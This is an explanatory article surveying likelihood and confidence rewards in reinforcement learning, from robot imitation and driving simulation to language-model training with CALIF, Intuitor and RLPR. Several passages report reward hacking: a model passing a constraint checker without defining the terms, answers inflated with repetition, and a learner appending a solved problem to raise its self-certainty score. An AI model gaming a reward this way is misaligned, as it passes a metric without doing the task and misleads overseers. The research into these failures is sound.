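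Ji and colleagues tested the energy as a reward on two robot-arm tasks. With the raw energy, agents stopped improving early, apparently because they stayed in common states instead of making progress. To fix this, the researchers centred the score by subtracting the average score of 16 random actions in the same state. Suppose the expert's action scores 5 at rest, where random actions average 4. When lifting an object, it scores 2, where they average −3. Resting has the higher raw score, 5 to 2, but lifting has the higher centred score, 5 to 1. Agents trained with the centred score did nearly as well as agents with a detailed hand-written reward, and adding a reward for completing the task improved results further.

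Even after centring, an agent can have reason to prefer some states to others. The centred score is highest where the expert's action stands out most from random ones, so an agent could gain by staying in states where the expert had to be precise. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a correction depending only on the state can change which policy is best.

The comparison by Ji and colleagues also shows how much copying has improved. On five robot-arm tasks, an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded 91% of the time and EnergyFlow's own copying policy 94%. Two methods that learn a reward and then practise succeeded less often, NEAR 67% of the time and that of Liu, He and colleagues 62%. Ji and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and a different setup might narrow the gap. But where demonstrations include actions and cover the task well, copying is now a strong competitor to reward learning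 and requires no practice.

### Subtracting the agent's own likelihood

Video and motion recordings often lack actions, so copying is harder to apply. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, developed a reward for this case called FORM. One model learns to predict the expert's next state from its current one, and a second model learns to predict the agent's. The reward is the difference:

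reward = log p_expert(next state | state) − log p_agent(next state | state)

The first model is fixed before the agent starts learning, while the second keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. Averaged over the agent's behaviour, the subtracted term equals the entropy bonus at full weight, so the agent does best by matching the expert's distribution.

The effect is easiest to see with the footage in which 60% of people take the stairs, 30% the ramp and 10% the lift. Suppose an agent has started to favour the stairs:

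| Route | Expert | Agent | Likelihood reward | FORM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 60% | 90% | −0.51 | −0.41 |
| Ramp | 30% | 8% | −1.20 | +1.32 |
| Lift | 10% | 2% | −2.30 | +1.61 |

The likelihood reward pushes the agent further towards the stairs, whereas FORM's reward pushes it towards the two neglected routes. FORM's reward reaches zero for all three routes only when the agent matches the expert. The subtraction in FORM's reward also cancels the penalty for randomness the agent can't control, such as the television's, as any full entropy bonus over whole trajectories does.

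Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 simulated control tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. It performed similarly to a carefully tuned version of GAIL that also doesn't use actions. On humanoid running, FORM scored 691 and tuned GAIL 683, with the expert at 737. On humanoid standing, FORM scored 705 and tuned GAIL 856. Without the extra tuning, GAIL failed on all the humanoid tasks.

FORM was much better than GAIL at ignoring irrelevant details. Jaegle and colleagues added random zeros and ones to each state and kept them fixed throughout an episode. The expert data contained only a limited set of these patterns, while the agent could see any pattern. A classifier like GAIL's can use an unfamiliar pattern to identify the agent, however well it moves. FORM's two models predict each state from the one before, and both can easily predict a pattern that never changes. With eight extra digits,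 FORM kept its performance even when the expert data contained only ten patterns, while tuned GAIL became much worse.

These experiments compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the subtracted term. In FORM, the expert model's likelihood on its training data poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from the model, so the only way to check the model was to train an agent.

### When typical behaviour is the aim

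SMiRL, a method from Berseth and colleagues, rewards agents for familiar states, which reduces the variety of states they visit. It rewards the agent's own likelihood, which FORM subtracts to keep behaviour varied. Each new state also changes SMiRL's density model, and with it the reward for later states, so the policy receives the model's current parameters as an input to account for the change.

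Berseth and colleagues propose checking whether an environment suits this reward by comparing how varied the states are under a random policy and under one trained to minimise surprise. If the difference is small, an agent will learn very little from the reward. In Tetris the difference should be large, because only skilful play keeps the board from filling up. Stability can also be useful in itself. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which uses price signals to manage electricity demand, reports that adding a small SMiRL reward to the main one made simulated energy use more consistent.

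To test a self-driving car in a simulator, engineers want the surrounding traffic to behave as people do, including the less common things people do. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers alongside copies of themselves. A generative model of human driving scored each action, and the agents chose from the same list of 200 short movements as the model. Chang and colleagues tried the model's log-likelihood as a reward and, separately, a KL penalty with the same model as the reference.

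A public benchmark measured realism by comparing 32 simulated versions of each scene with what really happened. The last column gives the distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one.

| Training signal | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 |
| Reward for reaching the goal, plus likelihood | 0.69 | 21.05 |
| Reward for reaching the goal, plus KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 |
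| Penalties for crashing or leaving the road, plus KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.73 |
| The same, plus likelihood | 0.74 | 4.68 |

The likelihood reward contributed almost nothing, even though the whole aim was for agents to behave typically. When each signal was tested separately, the likelihood reward raised the log-likelihood of the agents' actions but reduced their entropy. Realism improved slightly when every agent took its single most probable action, and got worse when agents sampled from their five most probable ones. The KL penalty improved realism in both cases and preserved entropy. Chang and colleagues suggest that likelihood helps so little because people drive in many different ways. If 60% of drivers at a junction go straight on and 40% turn, a simulator that sends everyone straight on produces unrealistic traffic, even though each driver's behaviour is plausible.

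This is the clearest evidence here that a likelihood reward drops rarer expert behaviour. Returns on running tasks can't show such a loss, because a robot with one good gait scores as high as one with several. Liu, He and colleagues saw a milder loss in a one-dimensional task, where their agent's actions were close to the expert's on average but varied less. They considered this an advantage, since the best policy for a fixed task usually needs no randomness.

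Driving agents trained with the smallest model of human driving also scored higher for realism than the model itself, 0.73 against 0.64. Chang and colleagues conclude that agents can improve on their model by practising. But agents trained on the task reward alone scored about 0.71 in the main comparison, so most of the improvement probably comes from learning to avoid crashes and stay on the road.

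## What happens when a language model is rewarded for writing likely text?

A language model rewarded for likely text writes more predictable text. If the reward is averaged over tokens, its answers tend to become long and repetitive, and if it is summed, they become very short. Rewarding the model for its own confidence often improves its accuracy in mathematics at first, but most long training runs end with worse answers.

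### A bonus for likely answers

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The usual reward is the fraction of constraints met, which doesn't measure the quality of the answer. One request was for definitions of four musical terms, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. A model trained on this reward alone passed the check by listing the terms without defining them.

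Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checker leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer, and the checker stands in for log p(c | x, y). The missing part is log p(y | x), the likelihood of the answer given the request without its constraints. A list of words without definitions is an improbable reply to a request for definitions, so adding log p(y | x) should help.

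They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A frozen copy of the original model scored each answer given the request alone, and any answer that met at least one constraint earned a bonus of

0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token)

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | Answers meeting the constraints | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
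|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised the likelihood well above its original level, but quality was even lower than with the checker alone. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation. In the original model's answers, 71.3% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, but after training with the bonus only 17.7% were. The answers averaged 1,677 tokens and the limit was 2,048, so many probably ran on until they were cut off.

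The training algorithm probably explains how such a small bonus did this much damage. Going from −1.50 to −0.68 raises the bonus only from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting every constraint earns 1. But the model was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has it write several answers to each prompt, eight in this case. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers meet the constraints, four with a bonus of 0.02 and four with 0.05. Their rescaled rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed the check and four had passed. Giving likelihood a small weight therefore does little to limit its effect on training once most answers pass.

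### Why averaging invites repetition

Padding an answer with predictable tokens raises its average score. If the average is −1.50, adding any token with a probability above 22% raises it, and the tokens in a phrase that has already occurred several times easily exceed that probability.

The experiment's figures fit this explanation. If the first 485 tokens of an answer still averaged −1.50, the other 1,192 would need to average −0.35 for the whole answer to average −0.68. An average of −0.35 corresponds to a probability of about 71% per token, close to the 67% that Holtzman and colleagues measured for greedy text, most of which ended in loops.

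Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tried the sum and the average each as the only reward for solving mathematics problems. With the sum, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly got shorter and its accuracy dropped. With the average, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer answers until training became unstable. The model scored its own text as it learned in these runs, so likelihood inflation does not require a frozen scorer.

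### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

Yoon and colleagues' remedy is CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which rewards answers for falling within a normal range of likelihood. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen model then scores both answers given the request alone. Their average log-probabilities, ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one, set the limits of the range:

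| Average log-probability of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | The checker's reward |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | The checker's reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

For example, if ℓ₀ were −1.8 and ℓ₁ were −1.2, an answer that meets every constraint would earn 1.0 with an average of −5, 1.1 with an average of −1.5, and zero with an average of −0.7. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no answer gets the bonus, and answers above ℓ₁ still earn zero.

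The bonus is the same throughout the range, so making an acceptable answer more predictable earns no extra reward. An answer that goes beyond ℓ₁ loses the whole reward. As with the 1,000 coin tosses, a score far above the usual range is a warning sign.

The upper limit is rough because it comes from a single random answer. A second random answer to the same request would have an even chance of scoring higher, so CALIF can give zero to ordinary text. This seems to matter little in practice. When Yoon and colleagues estimated each limit from eight answers, making the range slightly narrower in one version and slightly wider in another, the results hardly changed.

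Removing either limit did matter. These are again results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Version | Answers meeting the constraints | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| No lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| No upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to the short, empty answers it gives when the checker is the only reward. Without the upper limit, answers grew longer and worse, but much less so than with the direct bonus, probably because a fixed bonus stops increasing once an answer passes ℓ₀, while the direct bonus keeps growing.

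Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with the checker alone in five settings: Qwen3 models of two sizes, each with and without written-out reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B, another open model. The table gives averages, except in the last row, which counts results on three other benchmarks. Those benchmarks score answers against written criteria for both content and constraints.

| | Before training | Checker alone | CALIF |
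|---|---|---|---|
| Answers meeting the constraints | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality where an answer went from failing to passing | | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Results better than the original model's | | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

CALIF's gain in constraints met was less than half of the checker's. But much of the checker's gain was worth little, because the newly passing answers had lost about two points of quality. The other benchmarks are good evidence for CALIF because neither method used them in training. The checker alone beat CALIF on only four of the 45 results, all of them about format.

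A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same thing. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to bring quality back to 3.98 left only 23.0% of answers meeting the constraints, barely more than before training. CALIF depends on the original model answering plain requests well, because those answers define what counts as normal.

### Three measures of confidence

When there is no checker and no answer key, researchers sometimes reward a model for being confident in what it writes. Let πₜ(v) be the probability the model gives to token v at position t, V the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and y₁ to y_T the tokens it actually wrote. The common rewards are:

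- Sequence likelihood: (1/T) Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ)
- Low entropy: (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v)
- Self-certainty: −(1/T) Σₜ (1/V) Σᵥ log [V πₜ(v)]

Sequence likelihood scores the tokens written. Low entropy and self-certainty reward certainty about the next token, whichever one the model then writes.

Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction. It gives every token the same weight, while entropy weights tokens by their probability. The two can therefore disagree, as in this example with a vocabulary of four tokens:

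| Probabilities of the next token | Low-entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | −0.43 | 1.19 |
| 49.99%, 49.99%, 0.01%, 0.01% | −0.70 | 3.57 |

The low-entropy reward is higher when one token clearly leads, while self-certainty is higher when two tokens are tied and the others are nearly impossible. In a real vocabulary, most tokens would make no sense at any point in the text, and self-certainty depends mainly on how little probability they get. It puts less pressure on the model to choose between plausible continuations, which may be why it tends to fail more slowly than the other rewards.

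### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with it on 7,500 competition problems without showing the model the answers, and compared the result with the same model rewarded for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
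| Competition mathematics | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing programs | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in mathematics as models rewarded for correct answers, and did better on programming, which was not part of the training. With Qwen2.5-7B, each reward raised accuracy on competition problems from 63.6% to 75.0%.

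Some of these gains come from learning how to present an answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts and scored 0.2% on school mathematics. After training with self-certainty, it scored 71.1%. It can't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have been able to do most of these problems.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, counted the correct answers of Qwen2.5-3B on about 500 competition problems, including those that were not in the required format:

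| Training steps | Correct and in the right format | Correct but in the wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The usual measure of accuracy counts only answers in the right format, so it rose and then fell. The number of problems the model could solve never rose. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but their own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

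### Later collapse

Zhang and colleagues continued this kind of training for 80 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on competition problems rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at step 20, then fell to 45.4%. Training broke down within 20 steps with sequence likelihood as the reward, and within 40 with low entropy. An instruction-tuned version of the model got worse from the start with self-certainty, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%, but a version specialised in mathematics improved from 53.2% to 67.0%.

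They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" often appear where the next token is hard to predict, so a reward for confidence discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third.

In one example, training with the low-entropy reward first helped and then harmed the model. The task was to find the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. Before training, the model found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training, it gave the correct answer in a short solution. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

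Zhao and colleagues did not find such an early decline when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty. Accuracy stayed near its peak through two passes over the same 7,500 problems, more than 100 steps. Some instruction-tuned models also made small gains, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on competition problems. The two teams used different training software, but neither team explains why their results differ.

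Zhao and colleagues found that the learner exploited its reward when a frozen copy of the original model measured self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the learner began adding an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised its reward, while its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the learner's current version did the scoring. But even when it scored itself, Qwen2.5-7B increasingly went on to an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given under the original training settings, so the researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem.

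In longer runs, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). One was majority voting, which rewards an answer if it matches the most common answer among the model's own attempts. At first it worked as well as training on correct answers, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

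All five rewards produced early gains and later decline, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, while rewarding average log-probability or low entropy led to repetition. The decline was more gradual with self-certainty and majority voting. Changing the training settings nearly always delayed the decline rather than preventing it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

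The exception was training on very few problems. With 32 or 128, the model remained stable for 600 steps, while with 512 or more it collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns particular answers from a small set without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a modest difference given that only the second model collapsed.

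*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by replacing average self-certainty as the reward. Its method sorts each answer's token scores from most to least certain, then chooses which answers to reward by comparing these scores with those of other answers to the same problem. The paper reports better results than earlier confidence rewards.

### The case for sharpening

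A language model can improve at mathematics by learning only from its own probabilities, even though they give it no new information about the subject. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* explains that computing the likelihood of a given answer is computationally easy, but finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard. A model may therefore be better at ranking answers than at producing the best one, and training can make it more likely to produce the answers it ranks highly.

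In the paper's test of the ranking, seven models answered each question in mathematics, science and logic up to 50 times, and only each model's most likely answer counted. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task per model, but not on every task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 attempts. In some cases more attempts made the results worse, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most likely answers were too short.

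The paper also reports that correct answers are generally more likely than incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence because it combines answers to different problems. Answers to easy problems tend to be both more likely and more often correct, which could produce the pattern even if likelihood didn't help choose between answers to the same problem. Choosing the best of 50 answers to the same problem avoids this difficulty.

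Sampling from a power of the model's distribution, as in Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling*, can also improve reasoning without training, and it did in Tomihari and Sato's test. Both kinds of evidence support sharpening as a way to use abilities a model already has. But they don't show that continued training on likelihood is safe, because a fixed model can't learn to inflate its score.

He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 competition problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

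### When the likelier answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and each answer has only one wording. A likelihood reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which cuts the right answer's probability to 31%. Raising the original probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling cuts it to 16%.

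Majority voting has the same problem. He and colleagues show that if the leading answer has probability p and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy for that reward gives the leading answer a probability of

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability rises from 60% to 80%. If this policy becomes the starting point for another round, the probability reaches 92%, and after a third round 97%. (Real training moves only part of the way at each update.) Early on, the right answer can still win by luck, as it would in 29% of votes among seven attempts. But the wrong answer wins more often, and each win makes its next win more likely.

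Sharpening can still raise average accuracy if the model favours the right answer on most problems. Suppose the model gives the two possible answers to every problem probabilities of 60% and 40%, and favours the right answer on 70% of problems. Average accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If the model always gives its favoured answer, accuracy rises to 70%. With these probabilities, sharpening helps whenever the model favours the right answer on more than half of the problems.

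Sharpening hurts the model on the other 30% of problems. Before sharpening, five attempts at one of them would include the right answer 92% of the time, so a checker or a person could often find it. Afterwards, no number of attempts would include it. A sharpened model can therefore do better when it gets one attempt and worse when someone can choose among several.

Selecting the response with the highest sequence likelihood can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the right answer more total probability, because the right answer's probability may be spread over more wordings. Majority voting avoids this problem because it counts final answers, however the model explains them.

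A result from He and colleagues seems to contradict this account. They trained a model by majority vote on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer was nearly always wrong. As expected, the model settled on wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. They suggest that becoming more confident in general helped on problems where the model already favoured the right answer. Better formatting, as in Zhang and colleagues' count, could also explain the gain.

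It is hard to know beforehand whether a model's confidence is reliable enough. He et al. propose a short trial with majority voting, which ends when fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer in the trial also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The trial uses much less computation than full training. It requires an answer key to check whether the rewards agree with the correct answers, although He et al. describe it as needing none.

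## What changes when the agent does not choose the text or data being scored?

When a dataset supplies the text being scored, an agent can't raise its reward by writing something predictable. It does best by giving each possible answer its true probability. Models trained this way on mathematics problems do about as well as models rewarded for correct answers, but on long written answers they stop reasoning. An agent that also writes the scoring model can still inflate its reward, because it can write a model whose probabilities add up to more than 1.

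### Why the logarithm matters

Suppose the true answer to a certain type of question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which it will be. A network gives A some probability and B the rest. Its reward is either the log-probability or the plain probability that it gave to the true answer:

| Probability given to A | Average log-probability | Average plain probability |
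|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | −0.78 | 0.56 |
| 99% | −1.85 | 0.598 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.60 |

The average log-probability is highest when the network gives A its true probability of 60%, but the average plain probability keeps rising until the network gives A 100%. Training on plain probability therefore pushes the network towards certainty in A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

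Statisticians call a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome a scoring rule. The rule is proper if no forecast earns a higher average score than the true probabilities do, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. The log-probability is strictly proper, and the plain probability is not proper. For the log-probability this follows from an identity, with p for the distribution of the data and q for the network's forecast:

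Σ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p) − KL(p || q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so the network can increase its reward only by reducing the divergence, which reaches zero when q = p. When the agent chooses the text and a fixed model scores it, p and q swap places in the sum, and the reward favours the text with the highest probability under that model.

The identity holds only if the forecast's probabilities add up to 1, so that raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others. A language model meets this condition because its last step rescales the scores of all possible tokens to add up to 1.

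### Scoring reasoning by the answer that follows it

A reference-answer reward is log p(a* | x, z), where x is the question, z is the model's reasoning and a* is the dataset's answer. The training program puts a* where the model's own answer would go. Computing the reward takes one pass through the network and doesn't require a checker or a sampled answer.

The quantity worth raising is log p(a* | x), the log-probability of the correct answer once all the reasoning the model might write is taken into account. The average reward is a lower bound on it:

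average over z of log p(a* | x, z) ≤ log [average over z of p(a* | x, z)] = log p(a* | x)

This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. For example, if half of the model's attempts at reasoning give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the average reward is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20. The correct answer's average probability is 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The average reward equals the logarithm of the average probability only when every attempt gives the correct answer the same probability. A model can therefore raise its reward from −1.20 to −0.69 by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on every attempt, without answering correctly more often. JEPO, one of the methods that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested, narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities of several attempts before taking the logarithm.

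The network that writes the reasoning also scores the answer, so training changes both the reasoning and the scoring. Each update makes helpful reasoning more probable and also trains the network on the reference answer, as in ordinary supervised learning. The network can raise its reward only by growing more confident in the dataset's answers, whereas a network that scores its own text can do so by growing more confident in whatever it writes.

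The agent still controls the reasoning, and some ways of raising the reward have little to do with reasoning well. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2". Reasoning that concludes "0.5" might give the reference a probability of 0.10, while reasoning that concludes "1/2" might give it 0.95. The reward is 2.25 higher in the second case, although the mathematics is the same. Yang and colleagues warn that a single reference may cover only some of the acceptable answers. The agent can also change the length of its reasoning, which had a much larger effect in experiments.

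### Log-probability against right-or-wrong rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. MATH supplied about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR about 39,000. For each problem, the model wrote 32 attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with greedy decoding and then with random sampling:

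| Model and problems | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

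With greedy decoding, the three rewards gave similar results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that rewards based on the reference answer do slightly better than the right-or-wrong reward. But with four attempts per problem instead of 32, the right-or-wrong reward beat the log-probability reward in three of the four comparisons, by up to two percentage points.

The log-probability reward did much worse when the model sampled its answers, as expected from the 60/40 example. A network that has learned the true split is right 60% of the time if it always gives the likelier answer, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if it samples. A network that puts all its probability on A is right 60% of the time either way. Similarly, the models trained with right-or-wrong rewards were almost equally accurate with greedy decoding and with sampling.

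The probability reward behaves like the right-or-wrong reward because the two have the same average. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning, the right-or-wrong reward for a sampled answer is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while the probability reward is always 0.3. VeriFree, a method from 2025, uses the probability reward to avoid the extra randomness of sampling an answer.

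Models trained with the log-probability reward give clearly more probability to correct answers that they don't choose. Their perplexity on the reference answers was 1.6 to 2.3, compared with 6 to 15 for the probability reward and 8 to 35 for the right-or-wrong reward. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so 1 is perfect and 10 corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten. Lowering the correct answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the log-probability reward by 4.6, but reduces the right-or-wrong reward by at most 0.01 on average.

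The reasoning itself helped on these problems. Supervised training on the answers alone, without reasoning, reached perplexities of 2.0 to 2.7, slightly worse than training with the log-probability reward in every comparison, and its greedy accuracy was only 10% to 18%.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the two models on about 50,000 proofs (NuminaProof) and about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers (Alpaca). The table gives the perplexity of the reference answers, followed by the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including a few tokens of formatting:

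| Model and data | Before training | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | Supervised, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 / 474 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.04 / 9 | 3.04 / 5 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 / 226 | 3.27 / 225 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 / 134 | 4.84 / 59 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.56 / 5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 / 84 | 3.66 / 17 | 2.44 / 17 | 2.44 / 5 |

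The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, because the probability of a long text is close to zero whatever comes before it. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Reasoning that raises the average to −0.9 makes the answer 22,000 times as probable, but the reward is still about 10⁻³⁹. The same improvement raises the log-probability reward from −100 to −90, which is easy to learn from.

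With the log-probability reward, the models learned to predict the answers better but almost stopped reasoning. This made the training almost the same as supervised training, so they reached nearly the same perplexity. Nobody rated the answers the models wrote, so the results show how well they predict the reference proofs but don't show whether their own proofs are correct.

The reasoning began to shrink because cutting it was the quickest way to raise the reward. Before training, the reference answers were more probable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning, and for a given question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank early in training, but it grew back. Qwen's reasoning on MATH averaged 222 tokens before training and 381 by the end.

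Attempts to preserve reasoning before long answers did not improve the predictions. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty on short reasoning both preserved some length, but made the reference answers less probable. Before starting reinforcement learning, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained one model to predict answers that followed reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched that of supervised training. They note that another team trained JEPO on long answers for about ten times as long and beat supervised training, so reasoning may help with much longer training.

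They suggest that a model may be able to reason internally while it produces a long answer, which would make separate reasoning less useful. The way the reward works may also contribute, because the model predicts each token of a reference proof after seeing all the earlier ones, so the proof supplies most of the steps needed to predict what follows. For a short answer such as "42", the model has only the question and its reasoning to predict from.

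### RLPR and a trained verifier

Plain probability can work for longer answers if it is averaged over tokens instead of multiplied. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards reasoning with the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.006 and their average is 0.54. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product is five times as large, but the average rises only to 0.55. One unexpected synonym in the reference answer therefore has little effect on the reward. But for a one-token answer, the average is the same as the plain probability, so the reward still favours complete confidence over an accurate 60/40 split.

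RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and raises any negative result to zero. In algorithms such as GRPO, the subtraction alone changes nothing, because it lowers the reward of every attempt at a question by the same amount. Raising negative results to zero means that reasoning that makes the correct answer less probable earns zero, the same as no reasoning, so the model gains nothing by cutting bad reasoning short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested an average-probability reward without this step, and on long answers their models' reasoning shrank to between 9 and 15 tokens.

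Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. They compared it with General Reasoner, whose reward comes from a verifier, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to judge whether an answer matches the reference. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Source of the reward | Four general tests | All seven tests |
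|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based | A program that compares answers | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner | A trained verifier | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole answer | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | Average probability per token | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR scored 1.6 points higher than General Reasoner and didn't need a verifier. But General Reasoner has its own training recipe, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Yu and colleagues also had to run VeriFree themselves, because its developers had published results only for other models. VeriFree trains only on reference answers of at most about seven tokens, which limits the questions it can learn from. When Yu and colleagues kept the rest of RLPR but rewarded the likelihood of the whole answer, accuracy on a test of applying theorems fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

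The researchers tested the rewards more directly with 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones. People marked eight answers to each question as right or wrong, and the researchers measured how often each reward scored a right answer above a wrong one. The rule-based program did so 95% of the time on mathematics but only 61% on general questions, largely because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The verifier dropped from 92% to 69%, largely because it misread complex answers. RLPR's reward did at least 2% better than the verifier on mathematics and 20% better on general questions, even when the small Qwen2.5-0.5B computed it.

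This is good evidence that the reward separates right answers from wrong ones in ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the answers came from a model that had not trained on this reward. The benchmark results are some evidence against exploitation, since a model that had learned to raise the reward without answering better would not have improved on the benchmarks.

### Giving credit to individual tokens

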